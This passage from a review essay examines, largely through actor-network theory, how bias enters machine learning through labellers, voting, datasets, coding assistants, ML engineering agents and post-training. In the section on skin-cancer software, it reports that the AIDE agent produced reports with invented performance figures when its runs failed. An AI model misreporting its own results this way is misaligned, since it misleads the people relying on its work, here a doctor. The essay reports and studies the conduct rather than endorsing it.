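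They also reject the view that the expert who labels the data is an oracle or a neutral sensor, citing evidence that medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings of the same image. They concede that models may perform better in more settings with more data, or more kinds of data, but maintain that this won't solve the problem because no amount of data removes the choices. They offer little argument for this last claim, although the arithmetic of voting, discussed below, gives one reason to believe it.

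The last objection is that documenting all these choices takes too much work. The researchers accept that it takes some work, but weigh this against the risk of trusting a model too much. In one case they cite, undocumented processing had made a public set of medical scans artificially easy to work with, and performance fell by 47 per cent on newly collected scans. This is a strong argument for recording how a dataset was made, but a weaker one for building several ground truths for every task, which would take much more work.

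### The people who apply the labels

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied who tells labellers what to see, whereas much research on biased labels has looked for the cause in the labellers' own opinions. In 2019 Miceli and her colleagues did fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and they interviewed 24 people across the industry. They drew their theory from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wrote about the power to make an imposed classification seem natural.

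In one job in Sofia, workers labelled photographs of the kind people keep on their phones. The client, a computer vision company, wanted to train facial recognition software. It emailed instructions to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The options for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". About 98 per cent of the labelling company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, a region not included in the list.

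The researchers expected the workers to find this difficult. The question surprised Ali, who managed the project. He zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes to see whether she was over 65 and told the researchers, "Everything is clear!" Nobody on his team had asked him anything about the job. The company's founder explained that when the workers did have doubts, they asked the client, whose interpretation "is usually the one that makes sense".

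In Buenos Aires, a potential client gave the workers more freedom by letting them invent their own categories for counting vehicles in a video of a petrol station. They began with five, then argued over whether an SUV is a car and whether an ambulance needs its own class. But they tried to guess what the client would value and settled these questions that way. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier job until the client corrected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. At both companies, good quality meant meeting the client's expectations.

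Labellers who disagree have strong reasons to keep quiet. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, analysed 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 people, including workers at the Argentine company and Venezuelans who took tasks from three online platforms. They use Michel Foucault's framework to ask how texts, practices and objects together produce obedience. In one task, workers had to sort faces by race, using American categories that made little sense to many of them. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts, said the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark his work as wrong if he labelled it that way. Some instructions warned that anyone giving low-quality answers would lose their pay and their access to the task.

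These warnings mattered in Venezuela, where workers reported a minimum wage of about one US dollar a month in March 2021 and earned around 20 dollars a week from the platforms. Platforms paid out only when a worker's balance reached a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, so a banned worker could also lose money already earned. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), which compares Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, likewise describes institutions too weak to protect workers from rules that foreign platforms impose.

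A researcher using ANT would recognise interessement here. The instructions, the scoring of answers and the payment threshold stand between the labellers and any other reading of the data, much as the mesh bags stood between the scallop larvae and the starfish. An inquiry into the labellers' prejudices would leave these things out, even though the label on that post would have been the same if Gonzalo had held no opinions at all.

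Instructions also help keep labels consistent. Without them, two careful people will mark the same scratch on a car differently, and a model trained on both labels will learn an inconsistent rule. Workers at both companies told Miceli and colleagues that clear instructions made the job easier. This kind of fieldwork cannot show how many labels would change if the workers had more say. Testing that would require giving the same images to two groups, one bound by the client's categories and one free to question them. In *Whose Truth?*, a dissertation on the same two companies, Miceli (2022) recommends that clients and workers document the process together, so that there is a record of any disagreement, even when the client gets its way.

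### Four votes against one

Companies often ask several people to label each item and keep the majority's answer. Suppose five annotators read the joke about an ethnic group being mean. Four find it harmless, but the fifth, who belongs to the group and has heard the joke used as an insult, marks it as hateful. The joke enters the dataset as "harmless", with no record of the fifth annotator's objection.

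Suppose the company tests its model on 100 jokes of this kind, each with the same four-to-one split, so that the correct answer is always recorded as "harmless". A model that answers "harmless" every time scores 100 per cent while contradicting the fifth annotator on every joke. No test against these labels can reveal this disagreement, because the labels no longer contain her answers.

In a more realistic test, the contradiction is harder to see even when the fifth annotator's answers are available. If the test also includes 900 comments on which all five annotators agree, a model that reproduces every majority label still scores 100 per cent and agrees with the fifth annotator on 900 of the 1,000 comments. All 100 disagreements concern her own group, which is easy to miss when the overall agreement rate is a respectable 90 per cent.

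Hiring more annotators in the same way does not help. Suppose the group makes up 10 per cent of the people available, and that all its members find the joke hateful while nobody else does. The chance that five annotators picked at random include no member of the group is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The chance that members form a majority of the five is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

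which is less than 1 per cent. With fifteen annotators it is smaller still.

The same calculation explains why companies use majority voting. If each of five annotators makes a careless slip 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is wrong is also 0.86 per cent. Voting is therefore very effective at removing slips, but it is just as effective at removing the considered view of a tenth of the population, and no one can tell from the vote count which it has removed. Högberg and colleagues, following the language researcher Barbara Plank, call such differences between annotators "human label variation", and note that some of it comes from inattention and some from culture, ambiguity or opinion.

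Plank proposes keeping the separate answers and using them. A model could then learn that a fifth of annotators find the joke hateful. But if the website hides only comments that more than half of readers would call hateful, the majority still decides what is hidden. The company has to decide whose judgement should count for which comments, and a dataset with all five answers at least lets it consider that question. It might give more weight to the people a joke is about. Even then, one annotator would be representing a whole group whose members may disagree with her, much as a hundred larvae were once taken to represent all the scallops in a bay.

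### Whose judgements train language models

Chatbot developers also collect judgements from people. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the second model gives each answer a single score, it combines the preferences of people who disagree, much as a vote does.

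Högberg and colleagues cite the best-known early case, in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the judgements of about 40 contractors to adapt GPT-3 in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues warned that the contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" whom the models would affect. The case shows that a very small group can supply the preferences for a product with a very large number of users, although it is too old to show who judges the answers of today's assistants.

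The contractors' backgrounds may matter less than this suggests. Miceli and Posada found that platform workers doing similar jobs, such as choosing the better of two lists of search suggestions or chatting with users in the role of an automated assistant, also followed the client's written rules. If AI companies instruct their contractors as closely, many of the judgements in a chatbot's training are the company's own. Recruiting a more varied group of contractors would then change the chatbot only where the rules leave decisions to them.

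### Learning without labels

Language models do most of their early learning from unlabelled text, and a developer might hope to avoid these troubles by doing without labels. In unsupervised learning, an algorithm looks for patterns in data without being given correct answers. Bechmann and Bowker tried a standard unsupervised method, latent Dirichlet allocation, on posts that people had seen in their Facebook news feeds. It sorts texts by topic, treating each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together.

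People make decisions at every stage, so the "seemingly unsupervised model", as Bechmann and Bowker put it, "becomes extremely supervised". Researchers set the number of topics in advance, and if the number is low, a subject that few people post about is likely to be merged into a larger one. They also decide which words carry no meaning and can be removed. Translating the posts into a single language loses nuances of the original, and leaving out people who post very little or a great deal changes whose reading the topics describe. The algorithm then returns lists of words, and the researchers decide what each list is about and whether it is meaningful. If it is not, they change the settings and run the algorithm again.

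The paper offers the case as an illustration and does not measure whether any group fared worse. It also identifies one practical danger. If developers leave race, gender or income out of the data so that a system cannot consider them, nobody can use that data to check whether the system's results differ by those characteristics.

Researchers also use ground truths to show that an unsupervised algorithm works. Jaton looked at four papers on such algorithms, all finalists for the best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2019. In each, the researchers tested their algorithm against a dataset that people had labelled. He chose the papers more or less arbitrarily, so they do not show how common this is, but he argues that researchers in general need a shared set of answers to demonstrate that their algorithm beats anyone else's.

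*The practices and politics of machine learning* (Lee, 2025) is a field guide for ethnographers who want to watch people make such decisions. Lee, who works in science and technology studies, the wider field to which ANT belongs, identifies four "moments of translation": feature extraction, vectorization, clustering and data drift. The phrase recalls Callon, but Lee uses it for technical steps. Lee argues that technical work becomes political choice at each of them.

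A program that ranks job applicants illustrates feature extraction and vectorization. In feature extraction, somebody selects the facts about each applicant that the model will use, here years of experience and the length of any career break. Vectorization turns these facts into a list of numbers that gives the applicant's position in a mathematical space, where applicants who differ more are farther apart. Anna has 10 years of experience and no break. Beth has 10 years and took a 12-month break to look after a child. Carl has 4 years and no break.

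If the engineer records breaks in months, Anna is at (10, 0), Beth at (10, 12) and Carl at (4, 0). Beth is 12 units from Anna and Carl is 6, so the model treats Carl as more like Anna. If the engineer records breaks in years, Beth moves to (10, 1) and is 1 unit from Anna, while Carl is still 6 units away. To avoid this problem, engineers often rescale the features so that their values are equally spread out. With these three applicants, rescaling puts Beth and Carl at the same distance from Anna, so neither counts as more like her.

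The third moment, clustering, groups people by these distances. If breaks are measured in months, an algorithm set to form two groups puts Anna with Carl and leaves Beth, the mother, on her own. If breaks are measured in years, it puts the two women together and leaves Carl out. No one has labelled anybody, and the data contain no column for sex or parenthood. The choice between months and years, which an engineer might make without thinking about it, determines whether a year of child care sets Beth apart.

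Data drift, the last of the four, occurs when the world changes and a model's data no longer match it. Lee asks how people build assumptions about time into data. A career break may once have meant that an applicant had trouble finding work, but mean something else after a change in parental leave law, even though the number in the column is the same. The meanings of words also change. A neutral name for a group can become an insult, and members of a group can adopt an old insult as a name for themselves. If the company's annotators judged its comments five years ago, their labels still reflect the older usage, and the model will keep scoring well against those labels until someone decides to have the comments judged again.

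## Datasets and AI assistants as members of the development team

The labels in a finished dataset remain in use after the people who wrote them have left. A team that trains software on the dataset does not have to ask anyone whether a comment is hateful, because the comments are already labelled. ANT calls this delegation, which means handing a task or a judgement to a thing. Development teams now also delegate work to AI assistants by having them write and correct code. Both kinds of delegation can change how the finished system treats people, even if nobody on the team intends it.

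### A door that keeps people out

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) uses a door in Paris to explain delegation. One freezing February day, somebody put up a note saying that the automatic door-closer was on strike and asking people to keep the door shut. Latour compares ways to keep it shut. Visitors could close the door themselves, but they forget. A porter could do it, but somebody would have to keep paying and supervising him. A spring, once installed, needs only occasional maintenance.

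Latour suggests finding out what a thing contributes by imagining what people or other things would have to do without it. Without hinges, for example, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again.

A device seldom does quite the same job as the person it replaces. A strong spring slams the door, so regular users learn to keep their distance while newcomers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it takes its energy from whoever pushes the door, so opening it requires strength. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in without help. The door also hindered furniture removers and people carrying packages, who Latour points out are usually working-class or lower-middle-class employees. He concludes that such doors "discriminate against very little and very old persons". This can happen without anyone in the building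 wanting to keep them out, so a researcher could explain the exclusion by measuring the force needed to open the door, but not by interviewing the occupants about their prejudices.

Latour calls the door-closer a mediator. Its owners wanted it to keep out the cold, but it also keeps out frail older people. An intermediary would have kept out the cold and had no other effect. The same object can be either at different times. A computer can count as an intermediary while it works properly, but if it breaks down, it may change the direction of a whole project.

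A researcher needs to study a dataset's particular contents if the dataset is a mediator. If it only passes on the prejudices of the society it came from, any other dataset from that society would have done the same, so there is little reason to examine this one.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) uses ANT to extend the idea of delegation to AI models. What people wrote and how they ranked a model's answers still affect its behaviour after they have left, much as a speed bump still slows cars after the engineer has gone home. But training also transforms these judgements, and the model may do things that none of them expected. Singhal adds that in most institutions one person can catch another's mistake, whereas a flaw in a model reaches everyone who uses it unless something downstream catches it. Singhal argues this from how models work and does not measure how often such flaws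 occur.

Delegation of this kind is older than AI. Lee's *Reassembling Agency* draws on more than a decade of fieldwork in the biosciences, where DNA sequencers and statistical software already contained choices made elsewhere. The scientists often argued about how much judgement to hand over. Some worked closely with a few specimens and feared that algorithms would spoil the data, while others had too many samples to know any well and wanted algorithms to remove the noise.

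### Twenty engineers who make music software

In *Opening the Black Box of AI*, Erbay and Joyce (2025) applied ANT directly to people who develop AI. They interviewed 20 software and computer engineers in the northeastern United States who design algorithms that compose music. Fifteen were academics and five worked in the private sector; fourteen were men and six were women. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Erbay and Joyce also did fieldwork at conferences and workshops on AI and music.

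Fourteen of the 20 interviewees defined algorithmic bias in technical terms. One engineer described it as the algorithm deviating from what its maker expects, which might make a result slower or less accurate. When the interviewer asked whether this was a technical or a social definition, the engineer said "Technical" and asked whether sociologists know how to code. By this definition, a program that composes excellent Western pop but cannot handle Turkish music is not biased if its maker expected this.

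Fifteen of the 20 engineers said they begin a project by having generative AI write code, and all 20 used ChatGPT to find and fix errors. Their main reason was speed, since searching thousands of lines for a mistake could otherwise take days or weeks. A company owner said that "nobody codes from scratch anymore" and that the firm used ChatGPT to sketch ideas and Copilot, a coding assistant, to write code quickly. None of the 20 knew how ChatGPT worked or what effects it might have on their projects. One pointed out that OpenAI does not disclose what data it trained its models on.

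The engineers also relied on other people's datasets. They most often mentioned Lakh, a collection of 176,581 music files in MIDI, a format that stores music as instructions for playing notes. None of the engineers could clearly explain why a few datasets dominated the field. They also didn't know who had made the datasets they used, where the sounds came from, whether musicians had taken part or whether there were copyright problems. When the interviewers pressed them about inequalities in the data, the engineers said that unbiased data are impossible because people are biased.

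All the engineers said their algorithms worked best with Western music. One expected a poor result if he asked his program for Eastern music, "because it is not based on that music". Another explained that music with intervals smaller than those on a piano is hard to annotate, and that somebody would have to do the work. MIDI makes this harder because it numbers notes by semitone and needs extra instructions for the pitches in between.

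Erbay and Joyce conclude that engineers' cultural and political attitudes are only one source of bias. They argue that engineers' training and a competitive market make efficiency the leading value, which justifies using ChatGPT and ready-made datasets without asking what they contain. Profit matters too. One doctoral student hoped to sell background music to streaming services and shopping malls, because "this is where the money is at". Questions such as whether to pay the musicians whose work trains the software come second. Erbay and Joyce call generative AI a "mediating actant" and argue that the resulting software reproduces the values of capitalism and Western imperialism. They add these two forces to their analysis because they think ANT neglects power.

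The interviews support this conclusion better for the dataset than for the assistant. The engineers themselves connect Western training data with software that handles Western music best, and they give a reason why alternatives are scarce. Erbay and Joyce write that the final product would have been different without generative AI, but they offer no comparison to support this. Five of the engineers did not start their projects with AI-written code, so a first test would have been to compare their software with that of the other fifteen. The engineers already wanted to save time before they opened ChatGPT. It may have helped them do so without bringing any new value into the project, which would make it an intermediary in this respect.

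The study covers one field in one region, and nobody tested the software for biased output. Erbay and Joyce submitted the article in April 2024, so the engineers were describing the AI assistants available then.

### Social bias in code that AI writes

Computer scientists who do not use ANT have since tested whether assistants write biased code. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) gives the example of a function that adds points to job candidates' scores according to gender. The rule is in the code and applies to every candidate, so the program discriminates even without a model trained on prejudiced ratings.

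In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 343 programming tasks. In one, the model had to complete a function that decides whether a person is suited to journalism. The task listed relevant facts, such as degree subject and communication skills, alongside personal characteristics such as gender and religion. The researchers ran each finished function on imaginary people who differed in only one of these personal characteristics. If the answer changed, they counted the program as biased, as with one that rejected transgender people.

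The researchers also varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. The table compares the default of 1.0 with the lowest setting they tried, 0.2. The last column lists the racial groups that each model's biased code tended to favour at the default setting.

| Model | Biased programs at 1.0 | Biased programs at 0.2 | Racial groups favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 69.1% | Black |
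| Codechat-bison | 40.1% | 19.4% | White |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 38.6% | Hispanic and Asian |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3% | 65.2% | Asian |

A company that replaced one of these assistants with another could therefore have changed which applicants its software favoured. One would expect this of a mediator. If the models had only passed on the prejudices of American society, they should all have favoured the same groups. Rabbi and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' training but did not test this. The evidence on race is also limited for some models. Claude 3 Haiku's code treated racial groups differently in only 4.3 per cent of cases, or about 70 programs.

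Bias depended on the temperature setting and the instructions as well as the model. CodeLlama wrote the fewest biased programs at the default temperature but more than three times as many as Codechat-bison at the lowest temperature. When the researchers told Claude 3 Haiku that it was "a fair and impartial code developer" and should reason step by step, the share of biased programs rose from 36.3 to 48.8 per cent. A separate set of AI agents worked better. They listed the facts a task required, excluded all others, and then checked the code against the list. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduced bias by 65.1 per cent. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the method would work on any newer assistant.

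In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models, including the more recent GPT-5 Mini, to write programs that train a model, a job closer to that of the music engineers. The programs were for tasks such as predicting creditworthiness or employee performance, and each task came with a list of facts that the program could use. On average, the programs used sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age in about 88 per cent of cases, with averages for individual models ranging from 71 to 99 per cent. When the researchers asked for simple "if" rules instead, the overall average was about 59 per cent.

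The models were selective about which attributes they used from the list. Llama 3.3 included 89 per cent of the sensitive attributes but only 11 per cent of irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour. A general instruction to avoid biased code had little effect. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, every program treated the sensitive attributes as ordinary predictors and included no steps to make the results fairer.

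Bui and colleagues describe what they measured as a risk of discrimination. A model that can use race may or may not treat racial groups differently, depending on the data, and the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased without using race. Looking for sensitive columns therefore cannot replace testing the finished model. Neither group of researchers gave the same tasks to human programmers, so their results do not show whether delegating the work made the code more biased. The user's persona may also affect an assistant's code, a possibility that *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) investigates.

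AI-generated data can also be faulty. For one of these tests, Rabbi and colleagues wrote some tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to produce more. They then had to correct the tasks in which GPT-4o had misclassified or omitted sensitive attributes. Without that check, one assistant's mistakes would have become part of the standard for judging others. These errors were in a test, so they do not show social bias passing from AI-generated data into a working product.

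### Assistants that build the whole system

The music engineers exchanged messages with ChatGPT while writing their programs. Newer systems, known as machine learning engineering agents, take raw data and a description of the task, then write, run and revise the training program themselves. Engineers who use them delegate many of the choices they would once have made, such as how to clean the data and which version of the model to keep.

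In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) asked two machine learning engineering agents to build software that recognises skin cancer. The training data contained more than 17,000 images labelled for skin tone. The researchers tested the resulting software on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. They wrote four versions of the request. The simplest was a dermatologist's plain description of the task, and the next added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third specified how to measure fairness, and the most detailed also suggested methods for achieving it. Each agent attempted each version seven times.

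The software that the agents built was less accurate than three programs written by experts, and its accuracy differed more between skin tones. Its results also varied more from one attempt to the next. An agent called AIDE, given only the instruction to be fair, wrote programs that did not use the skin-tone labels. When the request specified how to measure fairness, three of its seven programs measured the gap and included steps to reduce it. With the most detailed request, all seven did, often by giving more weight to images of the rarer skin tones, but the results were no fairer. For the darkest skin, the software was often little better than chance at telling malignant from benign.

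A doctor who asked for fair software in ordinary words would thus have received a program without fairness measures, and might not have been able to tell. Faults in AIDE's own code also caused some runs to finish without a working program, and the agent still produced reports with invented performance figures, which could have misled the doctor further. The researchers had to repair AIDE before they could continue.

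The comparison with experts is informative but uneven, because the experts' programs came from research on fairness in medical imaging and used a selection method designed to balance accuracy against the gap between groups. Replacing an expert with an agent therefore changed the instructions as well as who did the work. Richter and colleagues call the study exploratory. It covers one medical task, and the agents used OpenAI models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken.

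### Actor or tool

The company owner who described using ChatGPT and Copilot compared AI to a car, with algorithms as the engine and data as the fuel. Fuel is a good example of an intermediary, since a driver can fill up at any station and reach the same place. An engineer who thinks of data this way has little reason to ask who made the Lakh dataset. Calling a dataset or an assistant an actor suggests that it might affect the outcome, and a simple test is whether the outcome would differ if the team swapped it for another.

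In an invented example of such a test, a company wants software to rank job applicants. Assistant A writes a training program that uses the applicant's sex, and assistant B writes one that leaves it out. The company can train the software on old ratings from managers who undervalued women, or on work tests in which women and men did equally well. The table gives the percentage-point gap between the shares of equally able men and women who are shortlisted.

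| | Managers' ratings | Work tests |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 12 | 0 |

With the managers' ratings, replacing A with B reduces the gap by 8 points. The remaining 12 points come from facts such as career breaks, from which the model can partly infer an applicant's sex. With the work tests, changing the assistant has no effect. Replacing the ratings with the tests removes 20 points under A and 12 under B. How much of the bias comes from the assistant therefore depends on the data, a dependence that statisticians call an interaction. A researcher using ANT would say that the outcome belongs to the whole set of ties, but the numbers are needed to work out which change would help most.

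The result also depends on what the team swaps in. If the music engineers replaced Lakh with another collection of Western pop, their software might behave much as before, and they could wrongly conclude that the choice of dataset does not matter. A collection of Turkish music would be a better test. All ten models in the study by Bui and colleagues used sensitive attributes in more than 70 per cent of cases, so swapping one for another would not reveal what they have in common. Latour imagines removing the thing and asks who would then have to do its work. For a coding assistant, the equivalent is to give the same brief to a human programmer, which shows whether delegating the work matters, rather than whether the choice of assistant does.

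"Tool" is sometimes the better word, as when any assistant would have found the same missing bracket and it doesn't matter which one did. A careful engineer may also call a dataset a tool and still compare it with others, in which case calling it an actor adds nothing to the results. ANT's term "actor" is more useful before the test, when a team is deciding what to compare, because it gives the team a reason to include things everyone has taken for granted, such as a standard dataset or the default temperature.

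Some dataset swaps are not yet possible. An engineer who wanted to try a large, well-annotated collection of Turkish music might find that nobody has made one. The obstacles to making one would then help explain why the Lakh dataset dominates. They include the labour of annotation, a file format built around semitones, and customers who will pay for background music that models can already produce from existing data.

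## How finished components carry bias into new systems

An engineer building software to caption photographs usually starts by downloading a model that somebody else has trained. She trains it further on her own examples and tests it on a dataset that her competitors also use. Many people made decisions about sources, categories and labels before the model reached her, but she receives it as a single file with a name and version number. If some of those decisions disadvantage a social group, her product may too.

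### How many things come to count as one

Latour described how this happens in *Science in Action* (1987). He took the term "black box" from cybernetics, where engineers drew a box in place of machinery too complicated to set out and labelled only its inputs and outputs. One of his examples is the double helix. In 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick were still arguing about the shape of DNA, but by 1985 a biologist in Paris could call up the double helix on a computer screen and use it to study something else. The computer was a similar case, since a few years earlier its engineers had not been sure it would work.

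Latour argues that later users determine whether a claim or a machine becomes a black box. Each person who builds on it without questioning it gives the next person more reason to do the same. Anyone who wants to dispute it then has to dispute everything built on it as well.

People come to treat a whole network as a single thing, a process Law calls punctualisation. A viewer treats a television as one object until it breaks down, and then has to deal with its components and a repairer. Small businesses knew the bank BCCI as a place to keep money, but fraud investigators later found a tangle of questionable transactions. According to Law, punctualisation happens because nobody can deal with endless detail. While a network acts as one block, people notice what it does and lose sight of how it does it. This saves a lot of work, since an engineer who had to re-examine every component would never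 finish anything. Law also insists that punctualisation is precarious, because the parts can always stop working together.

In a 1991 essay, Callon asked what makes such an arrangement hard to undo. He called a translation irreversible to the extent that people cannot return to the point when it was one option among several, and to the extent that it shapes later choices. Returning to an earlier stage of a dataset is easier if its makers kept the original images and the labellers' instructions, but harder if hundreds of models and tests now depend on its categories.

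### Settled or hidden

In ANT, a black box is something that people have stopped looking into, whether or not they could see inside. Most writers on algorithms use the term for something people cannot see into. *The Black Box Society* (2015), by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, is mainly about finance and internet search companies that keep their methods secret. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity: companies conceal their code, most people cannot read code, and even experts may be unable to follow how a system with a vast number of interacting parts reaches a result.

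A published formula can be a black box in ANT's sense. In 2009 researchers published an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test and a patient's age, sex and race. The equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Anyone with a calculator could check it, and American laboratories built it into their routine reports. Patients in the United States can start collecting waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. If a white patient's estimate was 19, a Black patient with the same blood result, age and sex had an estimate of 19 × 1.159 ≈ 22 and did not yet qualify. In 2021 a national task force recommended an equation that does not use race.

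Nobody can find out why a chatbot writes a nurse as a woman by reading through the billions of numbers in its model. But the model is not settled, because researchers, journalists and companies often argue about such results in public.

Publishing a company's code can remove secrecy, but it would not have fixed the kidney equation, which was already public. In *How should we theorize algorithms?*, Lee and Björklund Larsen contrast researchers who go "under the hood" to find the politics inside an algorithm with those who stay above it and study how people interpret its results. They place ANT between the two because researchers using it start from the black box and examine both how the algorithm works and how it relates to what people do.

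### Choices that outlive their reasons

Högberg and colleagues give an example in which nothing is hidden. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s to train and test software. Its makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers of the time had little capacity. This reduced each image from 16,384 numbers to 784. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that accept only images of this size. Anyone who wants to use them on a sharper scan has to shrink it first, although the hardware that made this necessary is long gone.

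The choice of 28 pixels has no obvious effect on any social group. The format has lasted partly because shrinking an image takes a line of code, so each user finds it easier to adjust a few images than to persuade everyone else to change the standard. Every new classifier built for small images also makes the standard harder to change.

The UCI Adult dataset took on a new purpose without any change to its data. It holds records from a 1994 American census survey, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Högberg and colleagues cite a history by Ronny Kohavi, according to which the dataset was originally meant to demonstrate a program for visualising data. Researchers on algorithmic fairness later adopted it as a standard test because the records include sex and race.

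The income threshold then mattered in a way it had not when the data was used to demonstrate charts. Ding and colleagues' *Retiring Adult* (2021) pointed out that nearly nine in ten women and Black people fell below it, compared with about three-quarters of the population. A program that predicts "below" for everybody would be right about nearly nine in ten women and a noticeably smaller share of men. By that measure it would seem to serve women better, though it has learned nothing about anyone. The paper offered newer census data in which researchers can move the threshold, so anyone willing to give up comparison with older results can open this black box.

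ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs, passed through more layers of reuse. *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton and colleagues, 2021), a critical history of ImageNet, treats datasets as infrastructure and does not rely on ANT. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in the 1980s. They gathered pictures through search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its category. Denton and colleagues find that texts about the project assume that more data is better, that computation can settle what images mean, and that some of the labour can stay hidden.

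An annual contest on 1,000 of ImageNet's categories turned the dataset into a benchmark, a shared test for comparing methods. After a neural network won by a wide margin in 2012, doing well on ImageNet became an obligatory passage point for new work on image recognition. Researchers then downloaded networks already trained on ImageNet and adapted them to other tasks, such as reading medical scans. A network reused in this way is called a base model.

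ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, whose nouns for people include insults. About ten years after releasing the dataset, its makers reviewed 2,832 categories of people and judged 1,593 of them unsafe. Deleting a category does not change models already trained on it. The damage was probably limited, because most reused networks were trained on the 1,000 contest categories, which include hardly any kinds of people. Those networks never learned the insults, but they did learn from whoever happened to appear in the photographs. Benchmark results also depend on how the images were chosen. Högberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who found that sampling images differently could greatly change models' accuracy, even with the same source and labelling process.

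Reuse multiplies the work of correcting an early choice. Suppose researchers train 4 base models on a dataset, other teams adapt each one to 25 tasks, and each adapted model goes into 10 products. Correcting a category in the dataset is one job, but removing its effects could mean retraining 4 base models, repeating 100 adaptations and testing 1,000 products again. Most of the people doing this work would have had no part in choosing the category. All of it would be necessary only if the bias carried through from the dataset to every product.

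### Bias that survives further training

Developers first train a language model on text (pre-training), then adapt it with further training (post-training). In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 copies of models, saved at different points in training, to find when stereotypes enter. This is a computer science study with no connection to ANT.

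Their main tests use paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50 per cent means no overall preference. On one test, the smallest of their OLMo 2 models scored 46 per cent before training and 58 per cent after 20,000 steps. Its bias rose most steeply in about the first 7 per cent of pre-training, while it was also learning basic English. The overall score then changed little, even during post-training. The model tended to favour the stereotype most strongly in pairs whose words often occurred together in its training text.

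The researchers also looked inside several models. They scrambled the word for the group, here "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. Then they put back the original internal values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned:

recovery = (restored − scrambled) ÷ (original − scrambled)

If the preference is 0.10 originally, 0.02 after scrambling and 0.08 after restoration, then restoration recovers 0.06 of the 0.08 lost, or 0.75, which suggests that this part of the network contributes substantially to the preference. Yahia and colleagues repeated the procedure with values transplanted from a base model into its post-trained version, and the other way round. The transplants worked about as well as a model's own values. Post-training had left the mechanism behind the stereotype largely intact but changed the strength of the preference.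 For stereotypes about professions, the preference rose by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2.

Leaving Reddit out of the pre-training text brought gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Repeating the training with a different random starting point changed the score for stereotypes about physical appearance by as much as 19.44 percentage points, though that category has only 72 pairs, so this is a difference of 14 pairs. The overall scores are more reliable, but they come from models with at most 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest models today may behave differently.

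Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that bias persisted similarly in somewhat larger models. They gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun and asked which person the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. Across occupations, these gaps in the base version of Mistral 7B correlated at 0.99 with those in the version trained to follow instructions, and the correlation for Falcon 40B was 0.98.

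A correlation that high shows that the pattern survived, but not that the bias stayed the same size. If further training halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. The average gap fell from 40.87 to 34.06 per cent in Mistral and from 30.93 to 29.46 per cent in Falcon. An applicant for a job as a carpenter would care about both the direction of the model's bias and its size.

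Post-training can also shift a model's gender bias in a new direction without removing the old pattern. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) prompted four successive versions of OLMo 3 to write short life stories about people in 15 occupations. In the 9,600 stories whose prompts did not give the person's gender, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third.

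Such a shift affects some occupations much more than others. If a base model makes half the characters in an occupation women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises the share to 76 per cent, but a share of 1 per cent rises only to about 3 per cent. Gadhia and colleagues found that carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women and secretaries the most likely. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the models chose women more often than their share of the American workforce. The ranking of occupations hardly moved, but someone who looked only at the total number of women might conclude that post-training had removed the bias or even overcorrected it.

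### Safety training and the wording of the test

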